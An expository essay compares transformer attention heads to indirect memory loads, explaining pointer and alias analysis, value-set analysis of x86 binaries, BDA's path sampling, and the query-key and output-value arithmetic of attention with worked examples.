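# Attention as content-addressed memory access, compared with pointer and alias analysis

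## Computed addresses in programs and in transformers

An indirect memory access is a read or write whose location depends on a value the program computes while it runs. Compiled programs contain many of them, and pointer analysis aims to determine, before a program runs, which locations each one can reach. Transformers, the neural networks behind large language models, have comparable components called attention heads. Each head fetches information from a place in the text so far, and the text itself determines which place. Tracing how a name in the first line of a prompt shaped the answer therefore requires finding out where the heads read, much as tracing where a program got a number requires finding out where its loads read.

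### Registers, memory and pointers

A processor keeps data in registers and memory. Registers are a small number of slots inside the processor, each with a fixed name, such as eax, edx or edi on the x86 processors in most PCs and servers. Memory is far larger and consists of numbered bytes. A byte's number is its address. Most calculation happens in registers, so programs often load values from memory and store results back.

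Balakrishnan and Reps (2004), in *Analyzing Memory Accesses in x86 Executables*, work through a small compiled C program that contains both ways of specifying where to read:

`mov edx, [4]`

`mov eax, [edi]`

In each line, `mov` copies the item on the right into the register on the left, and the square brackets mean "the contents of memory at this address". The first line uses direct addressing. The address, 4, is written in the instruction, so a reader can tell from that line alone that edx receives the global variable stored there. The second line uses indirect addressing. The processor treats the number currently in edi as an address and copies the contents of that address into eax. The line looks the same whether edi holds 4 or 4,000, so a reader cannot tell which address it reads without knowing that value.

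Finding that out means working backwards. The instruction just before the second load fills edi from the stack, the region of memory that holds a procedure's local variables. Much earlier, another instruction had put the address of the first element of a ten-element array into that stack slot, so the load reads that element. In the meantime, a loop has filled the array, writing five elements through an address in eax and five through an address in ebx. The store through eax wrote the value that the program returns, but one can only establish this by tracking eax and ebx as well as edi.

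Balakrishnan and Reps describe two earlier methods that analyze this program incorrectly. One could not determine the value of edi, so it had to assume that the memory operands addressed through edi, eax and ebx might all refer to the same location. Every instruction in the program then seemed relevant to the result. The other assumed that no two expressions ever share a location, so it missed the whole loop, including the instruction that wrote the returned value.

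In C, a pointer is a variable whose value is an address. The tutorial slides in *A Next Generation Platform for Analyzing Executables* translate a load through a register into C's star operator, which means "the thing this points to". Two expressions that refer to the same location are aliases. They may-alias if this happens in some run of the program and must-alias if it happens in every run. If a store through a pointer may write to the variable x, the compiler cannot keep using an old copy of x. If the store must write to x, the compiler can also assume that the old value has been overwritten.

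The survey *Pointer Analysis* (Smaragdakis and Balatsouras, 2015) defines the points-to set of a variable as the set of objects that it may point to at run time. If one branch of a program sets p to the address of x and the other sets it to the address of y, the points-to set of p contains both x and y after the branches meet. Alias analysis is closely related and concerns whether two expressions can point to the same object. According to the survey, all interesting questions about what a program does over all inputs are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them correctly for every program.

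Practical tools therefore approximate, and most aim for a sound over-approximation, which includes every location the pointer can reach and perhaps some that it cannot. The answer "anywhere in memory" is always sound but almost never useful, so tools try to shrink the set. Value-set analysis, which Balakrishnan and Reps built for executables, does this for the numbers and addresses that registers and memory can hold.

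These are static analyses, which examine a program without running it and try to cover many possible runs at once. Dynamic analysis observes actual runs. A debugger can halt the program at `mov eax, [edi]` and display the exact number in edi for that run only. Neel Nanda's *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, notes from a call with the reverse engineer Itay Yona, describes a typical use. To find the code in Photoshop that checks serial numbers, someone sets a breakpoint, a marker at which the debugger halts, on every piece of code that can open a pop-up window, then enters a wrong number. The breakpoint that triggers leads to the check, without anyone having to understand the rest of an enormous file. However, this approach finds only what the chosen inputs set off.

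### The reverse-engineering analogy

Nanda recognized the same two methods in his own field, mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the algorithms inside trained neural networks. Static analysis there means studying the weights, the numbers fixed by training, while dynamic analysis means running the model on various inputs.

The comparison between a trained network and a compiled program was already several years old. Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) reports that Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, imagined something like compilation in reverse, turning a network into human-readable code, possibly as much code as the Linux kernel. In February 2021, Voss and colleagues' *Visualizing Weights* compared the weights of image-recognition networks to compiled assembly instructions and the neurons, roughly, to registers or variables.

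The comparison reached transformers in December 2021, when Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They likened their aim to a programmer's attempt to turn complicated binaries back into readable source code, and started with attention-only models of at most two layers. A few months later, Elhage (2022) explained transformers to programmers in *Transformers for software engineers*, an essay on his blog Made of Bugs. He wrote out a nearly complete transformer in Rust and compared the research to taking apart a large unknown binary without its source.

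Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, gave the fullest argument for taking seriously the analogy between neural networks and computer programs. A network has far too many possible inputs for anyone to learn its behavior case by case. The same is true of ordinary software, but people can understand it because the code is a finite description that covers all the cases. A network's weights are also such a description, but people would need a way to read them. Olah's list of parallels pairs the program binary with the weights, the processor with the network architecture, memory with activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes on a given input), and a variable with a neuron or a direction among the activations. The list has no counterpart for the instruction that fetches from a computed address, for which attention is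 the obvious candidate.

The analogy has a weakness that matters particularly for reads. Nanda's notes point out that software stores its data in a few standard formats, whereas finding how a network represents anything takes a lot of work. Someone who learns that the register edi holds 4 already knows how to read that number, but someone who learns that a head read from a certain word still has to discover which of the many things recorded there the head took.

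### What a transformer does with a sentence

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For each token position, or slot in the sequence, the transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers that starts as a table entry for the token in that slot. Each layer of the network adds to this vector, which is called the residual stream. In GPT-3, the OpenAI model whose dimensions Elhage borrows for his code, the vector has 12,288 numbers and passes through 96 layers.

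Layers only add to the residual stream, so whatever one layer adds remains until another layer cancels it. The vector at each position has thousands of dimensions, so it can hold many pieces of information at once, each along its own direction. A direction that stands for a property a person can name, such as "this token is a first name", is called a feature. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to break each vector into a small number of active parts.

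A transformer layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions, while the MLP transforms the information at each position without access to the others. The types in Elhage's code reflect this division, since the MLP function accepts the vector of one position and the attention function accepts the whole list of vectors. If the prediction at the end of a prompt depends on a word near the beginning, attention carried that information forward, in one step or several.

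Each attention layer consists of heads that work independently and in parallel; GPT-3 has 96 per layer. A head at a given position can read only from that position and earlier ones. This restriction, called causal masking, exists because the model learns by predicting the next token at every position simultaneously, which would be trivial if a position could read the token after it.

An attention head computes three short vectors from the residual stream at each position, called the query, the key and the value. The query specifies what to look for, the key specifies what a position can be matched on, and the value is the content read from that position. The head compares the reading position's query with the key at every visible position, converts the resulting attention scores into attention weights that add up to one, and returns the average of the values under those weights.

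*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) gives an example from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and the model continues with "Sally". At the second "Aunt", the important heads have queries that favor names in general and the names of aunts and uncles in particular. The key at "Sally" matches both. The value at "Sally" carries the name's identity to the second "Aunt", where it makes the model more likely to predict "Sally". An earlier head had already recorded at the position of "Sally" that the name belongs to an aunt. The two steps together are known as induction.

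The same group's earlier tracing method had shown only that the prediction drew on the "Sally" position. Kamath and colleagues reject that as an explanation because it does not show why the model attended to "Sally" rather than another token. A debugger gives the same kind of answer when it shows the value of edi in one run but not how the value got there. Why a model attends to a particular token was still an open question in February 2026, when Lee, Belinkov and colleagues introduced a new method in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* and remarked that the field lacked tools to answer it.

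### Finding by location and finding by content

Ordinary computer memory is location-addressed, meaning that the processor supplies a number and gets back whatever is stored at that address. A content-addressed memory instead takes part of an item's contents and returns the items that match. Adding two words to the front of the Aunt Sally prompt moves "Sally" two positions later, but an attention head that matches on "name of an aunt" doesn't need a new address to find it.

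Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, place attention in a family of memories where keys serve as addresses and values as contents. Their example is a book's index, where the entries help a reader find a subject and the pages explain it. Older models of associative memory, such as the Hopfield network, are content-addressed in the strict sense because they compare the cue with the stored item itself, which serves as both key and value. A transformer derives keys and values from the same residual stream through separate weights, so training can shape the keys for retrieval and the values for use after retrieval. *Attention as Binding* (2025) suggests that keys can also encode roles, such as subject or object, and values the words that fill them.

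Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, looked for this division of labor in several language models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. They took pairs of prompts with the same number of tokens and similar structure but different correct answers. While a model processed one prompt, they substituted keys, values or both from the other. Replacing only the values, while the original queries and keys still determined where to read, was enough to make the models answer as if they had received the other prompt. This surprised the researchers, but perhaps it should not have, since a head passes on only information from the values. The result fits the picture of values as contents, but is weaker evidence on whether matching queries to keys amounts to looking something up.

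Some heads behave as if they read by location. In their one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found a few heads whose reads depend mainly on relative position, including one that attends to either the current token or the one before it. These heads use the same mechanism as other heads, but they match queries and keys on information about position instead of meaning.

### The correspondence

The table pairs the concepts of the two fields. Later sections test each row.

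| In a program | In a transformer |
|---|---|
| Load instruction, such as `mov eax, [edi]` | Attention head |
| Address register (edi) | Query |
| Memory location | Token position |
| Stored contents | Value |
| Points-to set: the locations a pointer may refer to | Read set: the positions that can receive more than a stated attention weight over a stated set of inputs |

Elhage and colleagues observe that where a head reads from is completely separable from what it copies, which supports giving location and contents separate rows. One combination of weights, the QK (query-key) circuit, determines where the head reads from, and another, the OV (output-value) circuit, determines what it copies. Programs have the same split, since the arithmetic that produces the address in edi is separate from the data at that address.

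The key has no row because ordinary memory has no equivalent. A memory address doesn't depend on what the program stores there, but an attention head computes each position's key from the position's current contents. Changing those contents can therefore change whether the head finds the position.

A read set needs a weight threshold and a stated set of inputs, while a points-to set needs neither. The threshold is needed because a load reads one location, while a head blends all the visible positions and gives each of them some weight. Without a threshold, every head's read set would be the current position and everything before it, which corresponds to a points-to result of "anywhere in memory". The inputs need to be stated because a head that reads only from names in English prose may behave quite differently on computer code or random tokens.

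The transformer is easier to follow than the C program in one respect. The C program was hard to follow partly because it also wrote through computed addresses, and two of its stores might have hit the same element. An attention head computes which positions to read from, but it always writes to the query's own position, so attention has no indirect stores and none of the aliasing problems they cause.

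## How static analysis finds where loads and stores can point

Indirect stores are the main reason pointer analysis is hard. A pointer is itself a value in memory, so a store through one pointer can change where another one points. Where a load reads therefore depends on what earlier stores wrote and where they wrote it, so an analysis has to work out the targets of loads and stores together.

### Points-to sets from constraints

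Andersen (1994), in *Program Analysis and Specialization for the C Programming Language*, turned assignments into constraints on points-to sets. His first example is a C program with four assignments. In the table, T(p) stands for the points-to set of p, and ⊇ means "contains at least".

| Assignment | Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `p = &x` | T(p) ⊇ {x} | p may point to x |
| `q = &p` | T(q) ⊇ {p} | q may point to p |
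| `*q = &y` | *T(q) ⊇ {y} | anything q may point to may itself point to y |
| `fp = &strcmp` | T(fp) ⊇ {strcmp} | fp may point to strcmp, C's function for comparing strings |

The assignment through q is harder to handle because it changes p without naming it. A solver starts with empty sets and adds whatever the constraints require. The other three assignments put x into T(p), p into T(q) and strcmp into T(fp). Once T(q) contains p, the constraint on *T(q) requires T(p) to contain y as well. The constraints then require no more additions, so the solver stops with T(p) = {x, y}, T(q) = {p} and T(fp) = {strcmp}. In a longer program, each addition can trigger others, and the solver repeats until a full pass adds nothing. It must stop because the sets only grow and the program contains finitely many names.

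The answer is sound but imprecise. By the end of the program p points only to y, but its set still includes x because Andersen's analysis is flow-insensitive: it ignores the order of statements and keeps one set per variable. A flow-sensitive analysis keeps separate sets for each point in the program, so it would give {x} after the first assignment and {y} after the third. The difference matters when the program uses the pointer between assignments. In another of Andersen's examples, a program sets p to the address of x, passes p to a function foo, and then sets p to the address of y. A flow-insensitive analysis reports that foo may receive a pointer to y, which never happens.

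Context sensitivity does something similar for function calls. Suppose foo returns its argument and a program executes `px = foo(&x)` and `py = foo(&y)`. An analysis that merges the two calls finds that px and py may each point to x or y. A context-sensitive analysis treats the calls separately, so it finds that px points to x and py points to y. Andersen's full method is context-sensitive but flow-insensitive. In his experience, most C programs consisted of many small functions, so ignoring the order of statements lost little precision, whereas keeping a separate points-to set for every program point could take an unacceptable amount of storage.

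One imprecise result can also lead to others. If q might point to anything, then after `*q = &x` every pointer in the program might point to x. Andersen's analysis stops with a worst-case message if it finds such a store.

### The limits of alias analysis

Points-to sets are a compact alternative to listing every pair of expressions that may share a location. Andersen mentions an alias analysis by William Landi that reported more than two million aliases for a 3,000-line program. Landi also helped show how much of the difficulty of alias analysis is unavoidable.

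In *Pointer-induced Aliasing*, Landi and Ryder (1990) define may-alias and must-alias in terms of realizable paths through the program instead of runs. A path is realizable if every procedure on it returns to the call that invoked it, even if no input could make the program take that path. Deciding which branches can execute is undecidable. *On the Complexity of Flow-Sensitive Dataflow Analyses* explains that the standard way to avoid this problem is to treat both branches of every conditional as possible.

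Under this definition, aliases are easy to compute exactly if pointers never point to other pointers, and Landi and Ryder give an algorithm that does this in time polynomial in the size of the program. With two levels of pointers, as with q and p above, finding may-aliases is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast general algorithm. Finding must-aliases is hard in the corresponding sense.

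Tracking aliases separately loses precision because facts about pointers combine. Suppose that q points to p on some path, that z and y point to the same object on some path, and that the program then executes `p = z`. Following q and then p leads to the object that y points to only if both facts hold on the same path. An analysis that records each alias separately can't tell whether they do, so it has to include the extra alias to be safe. Recording which pairs of aliases occur together doesn't solve the problem, because computing those pairs exactly requires knowing which larger groups occur together.

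Dynamic storage, meaning memory that a program requests as it runs, makes the problem worse. Landi proved in 1992 that no algorithm can compute exact aliases for languages that combine it with if statements, loops and recursive data structures, such as linked lists, where each item points to the next. Ramalingam published simpler proofs in *The Undecidability of Aliasing* (1994). The may-alias relation is undecidable (not recursive), and the must-alias relation is not even recursively enumerable, so no procedure can list exactly the pairs that belong to it, even with unlimited time.

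The two results differ because one path is enough to establish a may-alias, while a must-alias has to hold on every path. A search through longer and longer paths will eventually find every may-alias, but it can never establish that two expressions do not alias, because they might alias on a path it hasn't reached. A program with a loop can have infinitely many paths, so checking them one at a time never confirms a must-alias.

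Reps proved in *Undecidability of Context-Sensitive Data-Dependence Analysis* that an analysis is undecidable if it must match every return to its call and also match what a program puts into data structures with what it takes out.

### How value-set analysis represents memory

Andersen's method starts from named variables, which a compiled program does not have. Machine code also does arithmetic on addresses all the time, for example by adding 4 to a register to reach the next element of an array. Value-set analysis therefore tracks numbers and addresses together. Balakrishnan and Reps demonstrate it on the array program from the previous section, whose relevant instructions are these:

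```
 1      sub esp, 44        ; reserve 44 bytes for local variables
 2      lea eax, [esp+4]   ; eax = address of element 0
 3      lea ebx, [esp+24]  ; ebx = address of element 5
 4      mov [esp+0], eax   ; keep a copy of the first address
 5      mov ecx, 0         ; set the loop counter to zero
 6  L1: mov edx, [4]       ; fetch one global variable
 7      mov [eax], edx     ; store it in the first half
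 8      mov edx, [8]       ; fetch the other global variable
 9      mov [ebx], edx     ; store it in the second half
10      add eax, 4         ; advance to the next element
11      add ebx, 4         ; likewise in the second half
12      inc ecx            ; count this pass
13      cmp ecx, 5         ; compare the count with five
14      jl L1              ; repeat while it is smaller
15      mov edi, [esp+0]   ; get back the saved address
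16      mov eax, [edi]     ; load element 0 as the result
```

The register esp holds the address of the top of the stack, and `lea` computes an address without reading from it. Each array element takes up four bytes.

The analysis first divides memory into regions and represents each address as a region plus an offset. It doesn't use raw addresses because different procedures reuse the same part of the stack, one variable can have different addresses at different times, and nobody can know in advance where the system will place requested memory. Balakrishnan and Reps use one region for global variables, one for each procedure's local variables, and one for each instruction that requests memory. When main starts, esp points to offset 0 of main's region, where the return address is stored. This is the address where execution continues after main finishes. Instruction 1 moves esp to offset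 −44.

The analysis then divides each region into abstract locations, which play the part of variables. It places a boundary at every global address and stack offset written explicitly in the code. Here those are [4], [8], [esp+0], [esp+4] and [esp+24], which give the following locations:

| Abstract location | Region and offsets | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| mem_4 | global, 4 to 7 | value for the first half of the array |
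| mem_8 | global, 8 to 11 | value for the second half |
| var_44 | main, −44 to −41 | saved address of element 0 |
| var_40 | main, −40 to −21 | elements 0 to 4 |
| var_20 | main, −20 to −1 | elements 5 to 9 |
| ret_main | main, 0 to 3 | return address |

Registers count as abstract locations too. The array splits into halves only because instruction 3 happens to contain the address of element 5. In other programs the method draws worse boundaries. Balakrishnan's doctoral thesis, *WYSINWYX* (2007), has a similar example with an array of five points, each with an x and a y coordinate. There the method separates the first x from the rest of the array, so it confuses writes to x coordinates with writes to y coordinates.

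For each abstract location, the analysis keeps a value-set, which is a set of possible offsets in each region. Plain numbers count as offsets in the global region, because machine code does not distinguish the number 4 from the address 4. Listing every offset would take too much space, so the analysis stores a strided interval, a range with a fixed step. In the notation of the 2004 paper, 4[0,4]−40 means multiplying each whole number from 0 to 4 by 4 and then subtracting 40, which gives −40, −36, −32, −28 and −24. When a set does not fit this form exactly, the analysis uses a strided interval with extra members. For example, the smallest strided interval that contains 1, 3, 5 and 9 also contains 7.

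The step matters because it excludes addresses that a plain range would include. Suppose a register holds either 1000 or 1004, the addresses of two neighboring four-byte variables. A plain range from 1000 to 1004 would also include 1001, and a four-byte load from 1001 would return three bytes of one variable and one byte of the other. If those variables held pointers, the result would be an address that the program never computed. With a step of 4, the strided interval contains only 1000 and 1004.

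### The rules for loads and stores

Value-set analysis is a form of abstract interpretation, which runs a program on sets of possible values instead of particular ones. Each kind of instruction has a transfer rule for computing the value-sets after the instruction from the value-sets before it. For example, adding a constant to a register shifts every member of the register's value-set by that constant.

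For a load such as `mov eax, [edi]`, the rule uses the value-set of edi to find all the abstract locations at those addresses. If the load reads exactly the whole of each location, eax receives the union of their value-sets. If the load might read only part of a location, eax receives the set of all possible values.

For a store such as `mov [eax], edx`, the analysis must also decide whether to keep the old contents. If the value-set of eax refers to exactly one location, and that location stands for a single object in the running program, the new value replaces the old one in what is called a strong update. If the store could go to several locations, it will change only one of them, so the analysis adds the new possible values to each location's old ones. This is called a weak update. If a store may overwrite only part of a location, the analysis gives that location the set of all possible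 values.

Some locations allow only weak updates even when the address seems precise. A recursive procedure can have several copies of its local variables on the stack at once, and an instruction that allocates memory inside a loop can create many blocks. The analysis represents all the copies or blocks by one region, but a store changes just one of them. Balakrishnan's thesis points out that this is damaging for newly allocated memory. A new block might contain anything, so its value-set starts as the set of all possible values, and a weak update can only add to that set. Even if a program immediately stores a valid pointer in the block, the analysis still finds that a pointer loaded from it might point anywhere.

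In a loop, the analysis merges the new value-sets with the old ones each time control returns to the start, and repeats this until they stop changing. That could take an extremely long time if a pointer moves forward by 4 on each pass. The analysis therefore uses widening, which sets an upper bound to infinity if it has grown from one pass to the next.

### The array example

At the start of the loop, eax holds offset −40 in main's region. After one pass it may hold −40 or −36, and after two passes −40, −36 or −32. Widening turns this into 4[0,∞]−40. The loop counter ecx also grows, but the loop repeats only while ecx is below 5, so its value-set at the top of the loop is 0 to 4. The loop has no such test on eax, so the analysis finds no upper bound for it.

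The store through eax at instruction 7 therefore appears able to write to the first half of the array, the second half and the return address at offset 0. A write to the return address would be a serious flaw if it were real, because overwriting it is a classic way for an attacker to take control of a program. Balakrishnan and Reps remark that without further information, most loops over arrays would look like possible attacks.

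The missing information is that eax and ecx increase together. A separate analysis, using an algorithm by Markus Müller-Olm and Helmut Seidl, looks for affine relations, which are equations that set a weighted sum of registers equal to a constant. In this loop it finds

eax = esp + 4 × ecx + 4

Since esp is −44 and ecx lies between 0 and 4, eax must be −44 + 4 × [0,4] + 4, which is 4[0,4]−40. The store can now reach only offsets −40 to −24, the first five elements. Value-sets alone could not give this result, because they record what each register may hold but not how the registers vary together. The remedy works only for loops whose exit test depends on a counter of this kind. For other loops, the bound stays at infinity, which is imprecise but safe.

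The analysis finds data dependences by comparing what each instruction may write with what later instructions may read. Instruction 4 made a strong update to var_44, so instruction 15 retrieves exactly −40, and instruction 16 reads from var_40. Instruction 7 may write to var_40, so instruction 16 depends on it. Instruction 9 stores through ebx, which starts at −20 and only increases, so instruction 9 can never write to var_40, and instruction 16 does not depend on it. Both conclusions hold without the affine relation, which only removes the return address and the second half of the array from the places that instruction 7 may write.

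Someone tracing where the program's result comes from can therefore ignore instruction 9, along with instructions 3, 8 and 11, which are needed only for instruction 9. Most tools at the time did worse with the C source code, because they treated the whole array as one object. The analysis finds exactly where instruction 16 reads, but nothing about the value it loads. The location var_40 is 20 bytes long and the instruction reads four of them, so the rule for loads gives eax the set of all possible values.

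### Cost and precision on real programs

Balakrishnan and Reps ran their first implementation on eight programs, using a 3.06 GHz Pentium 4. Analyzing the Windows help viewer winhlp32, which has 108,380 instructions, took about 50 minutes, with 1,712 seconds for value-set analysis and 1,290 for affine relations. Analyzing the search tool grep, which has 16,808 instructions, took a little over three minutes. These times don't include modeling the effects of library functions, which the prototype ignored.

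Tracking the contents of memory was the method's main advance over earlier work, but it removed few of the reported dependences on grep and the compiler gcc, so the gain in precision was modest. A crude version that tracked only registers and treated everything in memory as unknown reported 217,003 dependences on grep, while the full version reported 201,584, about 7 percent fewer. On gcc the count fell by less than 1 percent, from 5.97 million to 5.92 million.

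The tool was also not sound in every case. When it could not determine the target of a computed jump, it warned the user and continued without following the jump, so the analysis could miss real behavior. Balakrishnan and Reps doubted that a tool that never missed a dependence would be useful in practice, and aimed for one that reported when its results might be incomplete.

The thesis measures precision more directly, by counting how many memory accesses the analysis resolves usefully. An access does not count as resolved if its address could be anything, or if it may touch a location too large for the analysis to track. Nearly all direct accesses, which use fixed addresses or stack offsets, were resolved. For indirect loads, which most need the analysis, the average was 46 percent in a set of small C++ programs, 29 percent in Windows device drivers and only 6 percent in ordinary Windows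 programs. These figures already include better abstract locations, obtained by repeatedly using the results of value-set analysis to refine the boundaries between variables.

Balakrishnan blamed much of the imprecision on widening, and found that the treatment of procedure calls made it worse. When a procedure returned, the analysis replaced the caller's value-sets with the procedure's final ones for almost all of memory. If two parts of a program called the same procedure, a variable the procedure never accessed could therefore pick up values from the other caller, including bounds that widening had pushed to infinity. The remedy was to keep the caller's own value-sets for everything the procedure could not modify. For the device drivers, this raised the share of resolved indirect loads from 29 to 81 percent, but the larger drivers took two to five times as long to analyze. One with 23,430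 instructions went from 52 minutes to nearly three and a half hours.

The thesis also reduced the problem with newly requested memory by representing the most recent block from each request separately from the older ones, so the analysis could make strong updates to the recent block. In a virtual-function call, the program looks up the function's address in a table as it runs. The analysis resolved an average of 60 percent of these calls in the C++ programs it could handle, while the previous version had resolved none.

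### Sampling paths instead of covering them all

Zhang, You and colleagues took a different approach in *BDA* (2019), arguing that many uses of binary analysis can tolerate a few missed dependences but not many false ones. They considered value-set analysis imprecise because it merges all paths at every step, and each calculation on the merged sets can add values that no path produces. For example, adding {0, 4} to {0, 6} can give only 0, 4, 6 or 10. But the rule for adding strided intervals gives the result a step of 2, the greatest common divisor of the two steps. The result therefore also includes 2 and 8, and a long program repeats such additions many times.

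BDA instead samples complete paths through the program and follows them one at a time, keeping a single value for each register at each step. It assigns random values to inputs that come from outside the program.

The difficulty is choosing paths fairly. Tossing a coin at every branch heavily favors short paths. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a function that makes five checks in a row and exits if any of them succeeds, which gives it six paths. With coin tosses, the path that exits at the first check has probability 1/2, while the one that gets past all five has probability 1/32. BDA first counts how many paths lie beyond each branch and weights its choices accordingly. In the example, it exits at the first check with probability 1/6 and continues with probability 5/6. Weighting each later check by its own path counts gives every path a probability of 1/6. In whole programs, the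 counts become so large that BDA allows 600,000 bits for each.

If paths are sampled fairly and a dependence shows up on a fraction k of all paths, then N samples miss it with probability (1 − k)^N. For a dependence on one path in 2,000, 10,000 samples leave a risk of about 0.7 percent. This guarantee is weaker in practice because nobody knows k for a given dependence, and because BDA changes the set of paths by limiting how often it repeats loops that depend on the input.

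After sampling, BDA combines the addresses it collected from different paths, in case a store on one path could affect a load on another. This step brings back some of the merging that the method was designed to avoid, but it computes no new addresses. Without it, BDA missed 4.57 percent of the dependences that occurred in runs of the test programs, and with it only 0.18 percent. The step also produced more false alarms. The share of reported dependences in which the store and the load involved different data types, a strong sign of an error, rose from 38 to 53 percent.

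The evaluation mainly compared BDA with Alto, a tool built on the earlier method that could not determine edi in the array example. Across 11 standard test programs, Alto reported on average about 75 times as many dependences as BDA. Alto missed none of the dependences that occurred when the programs ran on their standard inputs, while BDA missed an average of 0.19 percent. Those runs covered 81 percent of the code, so they don't show whether either tool missed dependences in the rest.

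The comparison with value-set analysis rests on much less evidence, because the public implementation that Zhang and colleagues used finished within 12 hours on only one small program, 181.mcf. It reported 23,068 dependences there, against 3,347 for BDA, and neither tool missed any of the 2,050 that occurred in the runs. The paper's headline figure, that BDA reports 6 times fewer dependences than value-set analysis, comes from this one program. BDA finished on every program, including gcc, in an average of just under seven hours, but it reported 692 million dependences for gcc, and 79 percent of them failed the check on data types.

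Giving up soundness therefore greatly reduced false dependences and let BDA analyze programs on which the sound tools did not finish. It also made some follow-up analyses practical. BDA found an average of 767 targets for computed function calls per program, compared with 4 for the commercial disassembler IDA, and missed none of the targets that occurred in the runs. On 12 samples of malicious software, it revealed three times as many hidden actions as Cuckoo, a tool that runs samples in a closed environment and records what they do. One sample waited for a remote server before doing anything else. The server was down, so Cuckoo recorded nothing, but BDA could trace the commands that the sample would have executed next.

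BDA's misses came mostly from loops. The compression program gzip, for example, has a loop that encodes a message preceded by a fixed prefix. BDA repeated the loop only a few times, so it found that the encoding depends on the instruction that writes the prefix but missed its dependence on the one that writes the message. Someone studying malicious software can tolerate an occasional gap like this, but a tool that must preserve a program's behavior while rewriting it cannot, because it might move or delete a store that a later load needs.

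## How query and key weights choose where a head reads

The arithmetic behind an attention head's reads is short enough to write out in full, and much of what we can predict about those reads without running the model follows from it.

### The score for a pair of positions

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and the attention formula that most language models still build on. Let x_q be the residual stream at the reading position and x_k the residual stream at a position it might read from. The head has two matrices, W_Q and W_K, which are grids of numbers fixed by training. Multiplying x_q by W_Q gives the query, and multiplying x_k by W_K gives the key. The attention score is the dot product of the two (multiply them entry by entry and add up the results), divided by the square root of d, the number of entries in each:

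`score = (W_Q x_q)ᵀ (W_K x_k) / √d = x_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_k / √d`

The raised T means swapping rows and columns. The expression is bilinear, so if either residual stream is a sum of parts, the score is the sum of those parts' scores. Researchers can therefore split a score into contributions from pairs of features.

Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a useful range. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the entries of the query and key were independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance d. Without the division, typical scores for 64 entries would be around 8 in size, and the next step would put almost all the weight on one position, which makes training difficult.

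That next step is the softmax function, which raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

`weight on j = exp(score_j) / sum of exp(score) over all visible positions`

The head hides later positions by setting their scores to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of exactly zero. The weights depend only on the differences between scores, since adding 100 to every score would multiply the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same amount. The head then multiplies the value at each position by that position's weight and adds the results.

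### A worked lookup

Suppose a head looks up the name of an aunt and can attend to four positions. Its keys have two entries, one for "is a name" and one for "has to do with aunts", and the current query is (2, 4). The value at each position is a single number. The figures are invented, and the scores omit the division by √d.

| Position | Key | Score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sally | (1, 1) | 6 | 0.973 | 10 |
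| Jane | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.018 | 20 |
| aunt | (0, 0.25) | 1 | 0.007 | 30 |
| the | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.002 | 40 |

The head returns about 10.4. A load from Sally's position would have returned exactly 10, so the other three positions have shifted the result slightly.

Suppose the text describes Jane as an aunt too, so her key is also (1, 1). The scores become 6, 6, 1 and 0, and Sally and Jane each get a weight of about 0.498. The head returns 15.1, close to the average of 10 and 20, although no position holds that number. Because Sally and Jane have the same key, every query gives them the same score, and this head always weights them equally. Programmers call it a collision when two items in a table end up with the same lookup key.

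When a head attends equally to two positions, it reads both at once and averages their values. Pointer analysis has nothing quite like this, because a load reads only one location at a time, even if the pointer's points-to set contains both x and y. The harm depends on the values. If both positions hold the same name, the average is that name. If they hold different names, and the model represents those names along separate directions, the average contains both at half strength, and later layers may be able to tell that there were two candidates. Vaswani and colleagues acknowledged that averaging reduces the "effective resolution" of attention, and gave each layer several heads to counteract this.

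### Few dimensions, two circuits

The product W_Qᵀ W_K, or W_QK for short, is a square matrix as wide as the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues treat it as a single object because the scores depend on W_Q and W_K only through this product. In GPT-3, W_QK would have about 151 million entries, but W_Q and W_K have only about 3.1 million between them because each head's queries and keys have 128 entries. W_QK therefore has a rank of at most 128.

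The low rank means that the head can distinguish positions along at most 128 of the residual stream's 12,288 dimensions. Two positions that differ only along the other dimensions have the same key, apart from a possible small difference in length. The length can differ because the model rescales every residual stream according to its overall spread before each attention layer. Elhage and colleagues write that a head is typically between 1/10 and 1/100 the size of the residual stream. Predicting where a head reads therefore requires knowing only a small part of what each position contains.

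The values go through a separate pair of matrices. W_V compresses the residual stream at the position read, and W_O converts the result back to full width, so the head adds this to the residual stream at the reading position:

`output = sum over j of (weight on j) × W_O W_V x_j`

W_Q and W_K form the QK circuit, which determines the attention weights, and W_V and W_O form the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies. To illustrate the separation, Elhage and colleagues imagine running a model that has only attention layers, saving every attention weight, and running it again with those weights held fixed. In the second run, the output is a linear function of the input tokens, so each token's contribution adds to the others. The model's nonlinearity therefore comes from computing where the heads read.

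The separation also causes errors, which Elhage and colleagues found frequently. One of their small models learned to continue both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". In a head that does this, the QK circuit lets "in" and "at" read from "keep", and the OV circuit raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay" for any position that reads from "keep". The head therefore also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

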